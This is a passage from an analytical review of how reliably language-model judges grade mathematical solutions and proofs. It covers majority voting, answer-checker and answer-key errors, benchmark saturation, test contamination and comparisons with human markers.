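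Mistral-7B, which solved only a quarter of the problems, chose as well as Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B would have scored three points higher by keeping its own solutions. Four judges are too few to establish a trend, but giving more weight to the better solvers would have favoured the wrong judges here.

Scoring solutions one at a time was barely better than choosing at random, which gives about 52%. Showing the judge three at once added eight to twelve percentage points, perhaps because conflicting final answers alert the judge to an error. The prompt included an instruction to work out the answer first, but the judges replied with scores alone, so they had no room to write out a calculation.

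The comparison does not include a plain vote over the four final answers. Such a vote would have been a valuable baseline, because Stephan and colleagues' judges did no better when they chose between two solutions than when they added a third answer to a vote.

### When a majority is worse than one judge

Combining verdicts by majority helps only if each judge is right more often than not. This is the condition in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, and for grading it has to hold separately for correct and wrong solutions. Judges usually meet it for correct solutions. For wrong ones by strong models they often don't: in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors. If three independent judges each accept 83% of wrong solutions, the share that at least two of them accept is

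0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 0.92.

The table shows the outcomes with three such judges, each of which also accepts 95% of correct solutions. It includes a weaker model being evaluated, whose errors each judge rejects 68% of the time.

| Rule for accepting a solution | Correct solutions accepted | Weak evaluatee's errors rejected | Strong evaluatee's errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 95% | 68% | 17% |
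| At least two of three accept | 99% | 76% | 8% |
| All three accept | 86% | 97% | 43% |

A majority vote makes the typical verdict more common, whether it is right or wrong. Three verdicts still contain more information than one, and a stricter rule can use it. If a solution needs all three votes to be accepted, the panel catches 43% of the strong evaluatee's errors. But when errors are rare, most of the solutions it rejects can be correct. With 25 errors in 500 solutions, the panel would reject about 11 wrong solutions and 68 correct ones.

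These figures assume that the judges err independently, but the evidence from frontier judges suggested a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that the judges all give the same verdict in 44% of cases and decide independently in the rest. The majority then rejects 72% of the weak evaluatee's errors instead of 76%, which removes about half of the gain over a single judge. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the majority would reject only 86%.

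Averaging scores, as LLM-PeerReview does, is safer in that the average's squared error is never larger than the judges' average squared error, and is smaller whenever the judges disagree. Zhijun Chen and colleagues show that the difference equals the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. But a smaller error doesn't always lead to a better choice. If a wrong solution that deserves a 1 gets scores of 3, 3 and 1, its average of 2.33 still ranks it above a correct solution that all three judges score 2.

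### Small and large judges on MATH

Many judges fail the majority condition even when the evaluatee is not especially strong. Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBoard*, had GPT-4o-mini answer MATH problems and kept about as many wrong answers as right ones. The judges graded each answer without the key. In algebra, only two of the 22 judges rejected more than half of the wrong answers. Some of the results:

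| Judge | Judge accuracy, algebra | Wrong answers rejected, algebra | Wrong answers rejected, number theory | Wrong answers rejected, counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.9% | 57.0% | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.3% | 51.6% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 36.6% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% | 34.4% | 36.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 21.5% | 27.0% | 41.4% |
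| Mixtral 8x22B | 55.8% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6.9% |

The best large judges were clearly ahead of the small ones, but newer small models such as Gemma 3 12B beat much larger older ones. The weakest judges did little better than accepting every answer, which would have scored about 50%. Even the best judges did much worse in algebra than in number theory, possibly in part because the labels counted some correct algebra answers as wrong.

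Bi and colleagues also rate the judges with an Elo system, like the one used for chess players. A judge wins a match if its verdict agrees with the answer key and its opponent's doesn't. They argue that this gives extra credit for difficult questions. But if every judge is matched against every other on every answer, a judge's wins minus its losses depend only on how many verdicts it got right, so the ratings add little to plain accuracy.

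Multi-Agent Judging is a proposed method for improving small judges. Several copies of a small model receive different instructions, for example to emphasise deductive or robust reasoning. Each copy gives a verdict with an explanation, the copies criticise one another's reasoning, and each may then revise its verdict. A majority vote decides the final verdict. With Qwen3-14B, the method was on average 2% more accurate on MATH than the best large judge.

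In the three subjects above, Qwen3-14B alone averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 86% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If these subjects are typical, the debate must have added nearly 20 points. A vote without discussion is unlikely to have achieved this, because Qwen3-14B missed most of the errors in two of the three subjects. The discussion, or the extra reasoning it requires, must have changed many verdicts.

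Debate did harm in Laddha and colleagues' study, but the judges had the answer key and so had little left to work out. Comparing the debate with equally long reasoning by a single copy of the model would show whether the exchange between copies matters.

### Judging problems that every model solves

When models solve nearly all of a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, but their solutions still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) attempts to rate models using only correct solutions. A judge sees two correct solutions to the same problem, in both orders, and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model.

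The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. They used seven or eight models of known ability from one half-year as references to predict the abilities of eight models from the next. A problem counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The judge received solutions to up to 100 saturated problems, and the researchers calculated the models' true abilities from the remaining, harder ones. The mathematics problems came from AIME, MMLU-Pro and other collections, but not from MATH500.

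Comparisons between the reference models show how strongly a difference in ability affects the judge's choices. For example, suppose a one-unit advantage in ability raises the log odds of winning by 0.8. If a new model beats a reference with log odds of 0.4, its estimated ability is half a unit above the reference's. The final prediction is a weighted average of these estimates, pulled towards the references' average ability. The baseline assigns every new model that average.

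Over mathematics, science, coding and cybersecurity, the mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for the baseline. In mathematics it was 0.42 against 1.32, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The results for mathematics also varied greatly between periods:

| New models from | Error, pairwise judging | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
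| Early 2025 | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Late 2025 | 0.27 | 2.23 |
| Early 2026 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The failure in early 2025 coincided with the first reasoning models in the study, whose ability the judge underestimated by two to three units. The baseline is also easy to beat when models improve quickly, because it assumes no progress. In early 2026 the new models were only slightly stronger than the references, and the baseline did better. A stronger baseline would add the usual improvement from one half-year to the next.

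The researchers chose each judge from the three best reference models, according to how well it predicted the reference models' abilities. Replacing the chosen judge with one of the other two changed the error by a median of 0.30. They consider the method robust to the choice of judge because the median advantage over the baseline was 1.09, but 0.30 is more than the average error of 0.26. In mathematics, a single judge did worse than the average of all three judges' predictions in early 2024, with an error of 1.61 compared with 0.58, and in early 2025, with 3.97 compared with 2.75.

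One published example shows how a judge can rank two models correctly without checking the work. The problem, from physics, asks for the eigenvalues of an operator. The stronger model gave a longer derivation, which falsely stated that the squares of two eigenvalues add up to 1 instead of 2. The judge preferred this solution regardless of the order in which the two were presented, praised its rigour and never mentioned the mistake. Length alone doesn't explain the method's success, since predictions from length and other simple text features were much less accurate overall.

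The advantage shrinks as the benchmark becomes more saturated. When the mathematics problems were limited to those that the eight best reference models all solved, the error equalled the baseline's. When they were limited to those that all 16 models, old and new, solved, the error was 81% of the baseline's. These stricter conditions are closer to the situation on MATH500.

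## Errors in the answer key, saturation and training on the test

The closer a model comes to solving all of MATH500, the more important it is to recheck the few answers marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-grades physics benchmarks and sorts such errors by cause: the model's answer is wrong, the answer checker failed to recognise a right answer, or the problem or its key is defective. A judge should catch only the first kind. In the other cases, a judge that accepts the solution is right, but its measured accuracy falls.

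### From a solution to a label

An answer checker such as Math-Verify first extracts the final answer from the text, usually by looking for a boxed expression or a phrase such as "the answer is". It then removes differences in typesetting, units and punctuation, and converts the answer into an expression that algebra software can manipulate. Finally, it tests whether this expression equals the one in the key, so 2√2 matches √8.

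An automatic checker can fail when it extracts an answer, parses it or compares it with the answer key. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used to run a leaderboard that included the 1,324 level 5 problems in MATH's test set. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old checker looked for one fixed closing sentence and gave no credit for a correct answer, such as 7/9, in any other sentence. It couldn't parse the pair of intervals (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞), a matrix or "100%", and it treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers. When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, each gained credit for 61 more problems on average. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually boxed their answers, which the old checker couldn't extract.

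*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows the same effect on MATH500. Qwen3-8B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and three checkers each graded all 4,000. The prompt specified a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to box its answers.

| Where the checker looks | How it compares | Qwen3-8B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The "Answer:" line | As text | 18.55% |
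| The "Answer:" line, then the box | As text | 78.15% |
| Math-Verify's standard extraction | As mathematics | 96.35% |

The second checker marks 874 solutions wrong, and Math-Verify accepts at least 728 of them. If Math-Verify is right, a perfect judge scored against the second checker's labels would have a true negative rate (TNR) of at most 146/874, or 17%. Zhou and colleagues also measured a TNR of 17% for Qwen2.5-72B on Qwen3-32B's solutions, but their labels were much better because they didn't rely on a single checker.

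Checking answers for mathematical equivalence can also be too lenient. In one of the examples, Math-Verify accepts x² − 2x + 1 where the key has (x − 1)². A model asked to factor the expression would therefore be marked correct for repeating it.

Math-Verify's grading also depends on answer format. After researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, its score fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. Many of its solutions now gave the answer on an "Answer:" line instead of in a box, and Math-Verify couldn't extract answers such as "Evelyn" or "north" from that line. Searching the line separately recovered 3.23 points, so most of the drop came from the change in format, not a loss of ability.

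### Error rates of answer checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on problems from MATH and three other training collections. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the answer key, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (κ = 0.93). More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to harder problems that only strong models solve.

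Their data also allow a rough estimate of how many of the answers Math-Verify rejects on MATH are correct. Among answers by DeepSeek's 32B version of Qwen that Math-Verify had not accepted, random guessing had a precision of 0.24, so about a quarter of them must have been right. A perfect judge scored against Math-Verify alone would therefore have had a TNR of about 76%.

A language model can recheck rejected answers. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 43% of the answers that had been wrongly rejected. A three-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a model trained specifically to match answers, recovered 92%, and 94% of the answers it accepted were right.

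Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, compared such checkers on answers from 19 models, with labels that human annotators had reviewed. These are the accuracies on mathematical answers, first for the collections that xVerify's training data came from and then for new ones:

| Checker | Familiar collections | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 94.8% |
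| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| xVerify, 7 billion parameters | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 96.2% | 95.7% |

The test is harder than ordinary grading because Ding Chen and colleagues added many answers rewritten in equivalent forms, so Math-Verify would probably do better on unaltered MATH500 solutions. But the best checkers in the test err on about 4% of answers, and Qwen3-8B gets fewer than 4% of its MATH500 answers wrong. A checker with that error rate would mislabel about as many of Qwen3-8B's answers as the model gets wrong.

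The risk depends on the type of answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the choice between a rule-based and a model-based checker for training made little difference when most answers were numbers, but a large difference when they were complex expressions. *TinyV* (2025) found that the main cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Ebouky and colleagues therefore used a program to check AIME, where every answer is a whole number, and GPT-4.1 to check MATH500.

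Model-based checkers go out of date too. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems with its own checking model. When this checker and GPT-5 mini disagreed, human experts found the older model wrong 96.4% of the time. An outdated checker can hide real differences between strong models and so make a benchmark look saturated.

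### Errors in the key itself

Published audits have examined benchmarks related to MATH500 more than MATH500 itself. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, including a multiple-choice version of MATH and the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a test for judges. They had 114 models answer nearly 21,000 questions and estimated each model's overall ability. Stronger models normally choose the keyed answer more often than weaker ones, so if they choose it less often on some question, its key is probably wrong.

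To measure this, Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each question. As a model's ability increases, the first curve approaches certain agreement with the key and the second approaches certain disagreement. They flagged the questions that the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4, combining several strong models' opinions, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. A mistake that strong models share could therefore pass for an error in the key.

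Some of the flagged labels came from older datasets whose errors nobody had corrected. Others belonged to questions with two equally good answers. Such questions are especially harmful in pairwise judging, because neither choice is a mistake.

Simple problems have wrong keys too. In one from SVAMP, a set of school word problems, Jake brings six balloons to the park and buys three more there. The problem asks how many he brought, but the key gives nine instead of six, as *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) notes. Some keys in GSM8K and a school mathematics test treat percentage growth as linear, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). *ASyMOB* (2025) describes an OlympiadBench key in which a stray comma turns ½√x into "½, √x", so a grading program rejects every correct answer.

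Harder benchmarks seem to have more errors. Ballon and colleagues edited 647 Omni-MATH problems, or 14.6%, though not every edit corrected a wrong answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and removed another 12.

The answer key is probably wrong for fewer than about 18 of the 500 problems in MATH500, because Qwen3-8B matches the key in 96.35% of attempts. A model can match a wrong answer in the key only by making the same mistake or by remembering the answer, so the number could be higher if Qwen3-8B has memorised some of the wrong answers.

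### Five wrong labels

Even a few errors in the answer key can distort a judge's score. If a model's answers match the key on 97% of the 500 problems in MATH500, the other 15 are marked wrong. Suppose five of those 15 are actually correct. A perfect judge accepts those five and rejects the other ten, so its true negative rate (TNR) appears to be 10/15, or 67%.

In general, if f is the share of marked errors that are actually right, then

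apparent TNR = (1 − f)·TNR + f·(1 − TPR),

where TPR, the true positive rate, and the TNR on the right-hand side are the judge's real rates. The same five labels do more damage as the evaluatee improves. This table assumes that every evaluatee answers those five problems correctly:

| Problems marked right | Marked errors | Real errors | Apparent TNR of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 195 | 97.5% |
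| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 97% | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 99% | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The judge makes no mistakes in any row, yet it seems to get worse at catching errors as the models it judges get stronger. Zhou and colleagues' result shows the same pattern, but faulty labels can explain only a small part of it.

Checking the solutions marked wrong takes little work when the evaluated model is strong, because a person can check 15 solutions by hand. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* reports that the benchmark's organisers corrected four answers in the key after comparing them with models' answers, and three of the corrections matched what GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Checking only the marked errors still misses wrong answers that match a wrong key.

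### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A solution can also reach the right answer by a flawed argument. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on olympiad-style problems. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in three rounds.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
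|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Only 49.6% of the right answers had sound reasoning. Typical faults were circular arguments, misused inequalities and patterns that the model had noticed in a few cases and never proved. (The paper's text says that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions were flawed, but in its table 57.7% is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning.)

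A judge that assessed the reasoning exactly as the graduate students did would reject all 29 wrong answers, but also 59 of the 117 right ones. Measured against the answer key, it would have a true positive rate of 49.6% and an accuracy of 59.6%. A program that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 80.1%.

The share is probably much lower on MATH500, because many of its problems are short calculations, where a serious mistake usually changes the answer, and because the annotators held their solutions to the standard of a proof. But a strict judge still loses marks under the key whenever it rejects a bad argument that reaches the right answer. A researcher who uses only the key should therefore ask the judge whether the final answer is right. Testing whether a judge can assess reasoning requires labels for the reasoning.

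### Saturation

OpenAI's o1 was already almost perfect on MATH in December 2024, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). Since then, models as small as Qwen3-8B have passed 96% on MATH500. The developers of the current leading models have largely stopped publishing their scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no official score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it cautions that a developer may omit a benchmark for reasons other than saturation.

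When a benchmark is saturated, judges have few wrong answers to catch, and faulty labels account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Researchers can get more errors by having judges grade older or weaker models, but those models' errors are easier to catch.

Saturation also affects judges. A judge that can solve nearly every problem can grade by working out the answer itself and comparing. A high score on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence of how it would grade problems it can't solve, where people would most want a reliable judge.

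### Problems that models saw in training

Some models were also trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each problem and let them continue. In one example, the prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words, which ask when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

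The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, the Qwen model answered only 2.0% correctly. Skill at mathematics can't explain how a model restores missing text exactly, so these results are strong evidence that the Qwen models saw many MATH500 problems in training.

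Recalling the questions is weaker evidence that the models memorised the answers, because a model that recalls a full question may then solve it in the usual way. Wu and colleagues therefore added a training experiment. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random raised its accuracy on MATH500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers produced steady gains. They conclude that the random rewards led the model to recall memorised answers. However, the new problems were long arithmetic expressions, which differ from MATH500 problems in other ways that could also affect the results.

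Several of the main experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, used Qwen2.5 models as judges. Wu and colleagues tested only the seven-billion-parameter versions, but larger models from the same family were probably trained on much of the same text.

### A judge that remembers the answer

Suppose a solution to the problem about 2<sup>24</sup> overlooks n = 24 and answers 6. One judge rejects it after finding the missing case, and another rejects it because it has memorized the correct answer, 7. Both verdicts match the key, so judge accuracy can't distinguish the two judges, even though the second is in effect grading with the key that the researcher withheld.

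The resulting overestimate can be large. If a judge remembers and uses the answers to half of the problems, and catches 30% of wrong answers on the rest by checking the work, its TNR is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%, compared with 30% on new problems. If the answer key is wrong and the judge remembers it, the judge gets credit for rejecting a correct solution.

A judge that has seen a problem won't necessarily use the answer. The problem about the sum of two primes is in MATH500, but Qwen2.5-72B still accepted GPT-4o's wrong answer of 25/36. Memory may therefore have raised the Qwen judges' scores by less than the completion rates suggest.

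A researcher could test for this by changing a number in the problem. With 2<sup>36</sup> in place of 2<sup>24</sup>, the answer is 8, and a judge that relied on memory would tend to accept 7. But altered problems still require the same method, so a judge that had learned the worked solution would keep some of its advantage.

### New problems

Problems written after a model's training cannot have been in its training data. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new mathematics competitions within hours or days of the event. Its first results covered 162 problems from seven competitions. For competitions with short answers, each model writes four solutions per problem. A program and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each compare the final answer with the key, and a person reviews every disagreement between them. Human experts grade the proofs.

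Balunovic and colleagues also compared models' scores on old and new competitions, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results would predict, and one early Qwen reasoning model scored about 40 points higher. Models may also have seen problems like those in new competitions, since eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems had already appeared online in similar form.

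MathArena tests how well models solve problems, but its material could also be used to test judges. Both the judge and the model it evaluates would have to predate the competition, which rules out the 2025 problems for most current models. Wrong answers would again be scarce. GPT-5 gave only about 46 in 520 attempts across four of the 2025 competitions.

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more errors to grade. Mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch, and the organisers planned to keep them private until late 2026. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the 340 hardest ones. Another 99 problems are submissions the organisers had rejected as ill-posed, and a model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. Even the best model did so in only 49.5% of attempts.

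The organisers accepted the hardest SOOHAK problems only if several large open models failed to solve them. This filter selects for difficult problems, but also for problems with wrong answer keys, because a model that solves one correctly is marked wrong. Two reviewers therefore compared the models' solutions with the contributors' and queried disagreements, and Son and colleagues corrected 87 problems in the process.

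## Comparisons with human graders, from MATH500 to proofs

Researchers can use an answer key to measure how often a judge is right about final answers. They have to compare judges with human graders to learn whether people would catch the same errors, and to test judges on the many mathematical problems that ask for a proof rather than a short answer.

### People and models on 40 MATH500 solutions

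In *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Le Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged models' answers to 40 MATH500 problems of medium difficulty. Half of the answers were correct. Each student judged eight answers shown alone and eight shown with the model's written solution. They had no scratch paper and at most four minutes per item. Three small models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged all 40 answers, either immediately or after brief reasoning.

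The table shows the agreement between models and students, measured by Cohen's κ. The last column gives the κ we would expect if both had the accuracies shown but made unrelated mistakes, assuming each accepts about half of the answers.

| Shown to the rater | Models' verdict | Model accuracy | Student accuracy | κ | κ if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | At once | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
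| Answer only | After reasoning | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Answer and solution | At once | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer and solution | After reasoning | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues chose the items so that quick verdicts on the answer alone were wrong for half of them, which largely explains the 55%. The models would probably do better than that on a fresh sample, so the rise from 55% to 85% exaggerates how much the reasoning or the written solution helped.

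Zhu and colleagues conclude that models that reason or see the solution can stand in for human raters. The last column makes this less convincing, because models and students agree about as often as two raters who are usually right and make mistakes on different items would. There is therefore little sign that the same solutions mislead both.

The students were 2.7 points less accurate with a written solution than without one, but each figure rests on only about 143 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report the students' accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. The solutions may have led them to accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones, which would leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

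To test on a larger scale what makes errors visible, the researchers used only the model raters. They rewrote MATH500 solutions by three models with seven or eight billion parameters, keeping the final answers. Rewriting the solutions as numbered steps, formal prose or simpler prose changed the raters' balanced score by between −1.7 and +3.0 points. Another rewrite, which compared the solution with alternative attempts at the problem and pointed out doubtful steps, raised the score by 2.4 to 6.1 points. New evidence about the answer seems to have helped the raters more than clearer presentation did. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the raters also caught fewer errors by some of the stronger models, but two of those models gave only about three or four wrong answers each on MATH500.

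### Forty-eight flawed olympiad proofs

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 as a grader of proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker OpenAI model, had written 24 proofs for each problem, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so 85% of its verdicts were correct. Neither giving it a correct proof for comparison nor taking the majority of five verdicts eliminated these errors.

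Because every proof was wrong, the 85% is a true negative rate (TNR), and a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The test can't show how many valid proofs GPT-5 would reject. With only 48 proofs, GPT-5's real acceptance rate for wrong proofs like these could be anywhere from 7% to 27%, even if the proofs are treated as independent. The proofs may also have been unusually persuasive, because they came from methods that generate many candidates and have a model pick the best.

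Accepting 15% of flawed proofs does the most harm when valid proofs are rare. If two proofs in 100 are valid and the judge accepts both, it also accepts about 15 of the 98 flawed ones, so only about one in eight accepted proofs is valid.

Human graders make mistakes on proofs as well. In the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, the human graders were an estimated 90.4% accurate. The majority verdict from eight runs of GPT-OSS-120B matched their labels on 87.7% of the test proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues consider this too close to the human figure for the corpus to be a useful test of strong judges.

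A judge can also score well on these proofs without following the mathematics. The researchers wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle and accepts the rest only if they contain a row of three dashes. The rule was right on 65% of the proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more correct proofs than the others, use dashes to separate sections. Stephan and colleagues' attempt to predict verdicts from wording has the same weakness.

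### Strict and lenient judges

A judge's instructions can matter as much as its ability. Mahdavi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on 429 proofs that experts had marked out of 7, counting a mark of 6 or more as valid. Their published figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were valid, and give these rates:

| Instructions to the judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
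| Grade the whole proof | 79% | 92% |
| Grade the whole proof, with a marking scheme | 80% | 94% |
| Grade every step, and accept only if all pass | 36% | 99% |
| Grade as a strict olympiad examiner | 26% | Over 99% |

A judge that grades step by step will fail a valid proof if it wrongly rejects even one step. If it wrongly rejects each sound step with 5% probability, independently of the others, a valid 20-step proof passes only 36% of the time.

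The researchers also trained a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B, on human-labelled proofs. On a separate set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. On 19 short-answer competition problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the same training lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 62% to 53%. The figures imply that its acceptance rate for right solutions fell from 67% to 17%, while its rejection rate for wrong solutions rose from 56% to 90%.

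The judge improved at grading proofs, but its grades on short-answer solutions did not agree better with the answer key. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it mainly learned to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications. That would help it grade proofs but also make it harsher on short-answer solutions. Some of these may deserve the harsher grade, because a right answer can come with a bad argument.

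### One judge for each kind of error

Inequality problems can combine a short answer with a proof. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) turned olympiad-level inequalities into problems with a short answer, such as finding the largest C (here 2) for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. A program or model can check the answer, but a sound solution still has to prove the inequality.

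They first asked one model to judge the answer and the reasoning together. On 80 solutions with human labels, they report, it agreed poorly with the people. They then used five judges, one for the final answer and four that each looked for one kind of flaw. The final-answer judge made no mistakes. For the others, the published percentages correspond to these counts, if a "positive" verdict means that the solution is free of the flaw:

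| Flaw | Judge | Solutions without the flaw accepted | Solutions with the flaw rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General claim based on special cases | o4-mini | 37 of 38 | 36 of 42 |
| Missing logical step | o4-mini | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Improper use of rounded numbers | o1 | 40 of 41 | 37 of 39 |
| Wrong calculation | GPT-4.1 mini | 46 of 47 | 10 of 32 |

Three of the four did well, but the calculation judge missed more than two thirds of the errors. It picks out numerical expressions and runs code to check them, so it can't catch a mistake in an expression it doesn't pick out. In one published example, a solution adds 0.4, 0.0294 and 1.6 and gets 3.1294 instead of 2.0294. The judge checked a different line and passed the solution.

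The judge for special cases missed a subtler error. A solution set a = b = c, found the best constant for that case by calculus, and gave it as the answer for all a, b and c. The calculus was valid for that case, but the judge mistook it for a general proof.

These results are probably optimistic, because Sheng and colleagues used the same 80 solutions to choose a model for each judge. For missing steps, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.50 with GPT-4o mini to 0.96 with o4-mini, depending on the model, so some of the advantage over the single judge may come from better models rather than from dividing up the task. The paper's headline F1 score of 0.93 is also an average over the five judges, whereas a solution counts as correct only if all five accept it.

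Requiring every judge to accept did less damage here than in step-by-step grading, because a sound solution faces five checks in total rather than a separate check for every step. Dividing the work by type of error also gives each judge a precise definition of what to reject.

### Marking students' exams

All the solutions discussed so far came from models. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 answers written by high-school students in real exams. Each model received a reference solution and a marking scheme with partial credit, and gave a total mark. The researchers also collected 224 model-written solutions to the same 14 problems and had experts mark them in the same way.

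| Judge | Same mark as experts, students' work | Same mark, models' work | Off by two or more, students' work | Off by two or more, models' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

No judge matched the experts' exact mark on more than 38% of the students' answers. When a second person re-marked 50 of these answers, the two human marks matched on 82% of them and never differed by two points or more.

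Matching an expert's exact mark is much harder than judging an answer correct or incorrect, and a judge can find every error and still give a different mark. In one answer, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, which is twice the right value. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake but gave credit for the later work that followed from it, awarding 11 marks out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Gemini was also too generous in the other three published cases, twice after naming a gap or omission in the work.

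Neither better prompts nor reformatted answers fixed this. Asking Gemini to verify the work before marking it raised the share of marks that were off by two or more points from 28.7% to 34.8%. Gemini and Qwen both stayed below 40% exact agreement when given two marked examples from the same problem. The researchers also rewrote 72 badly marked answers in a standard format without changing the logic, and Gemini was still off by at least two points on 89% of them.

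Mao and colleagues argue that judges are attuned to the way models reason and are worse at marking students' less predictable mistakes. Students' faulty steps were indeed harder for a small language model to predict than the models' faulty steps, but this doesn't show that unpredictability causes the marking errors. A more direct test would compare the judges' accuracy on predictable and unpredictable student answers.

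The two sets differ in other ways. The model-written solutions came mostly from small models such as Qwen2.5-7B, and weak models' errors tend to be easier to catch. The students' answers were handwritten, so the judges worked from corrected transcriptions, which may have lost or altered details. The marks had a similar spread in both sets, so a difference in overall quality is unlikely to be the explanation.

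### Which MATH500 findings hold for proofs

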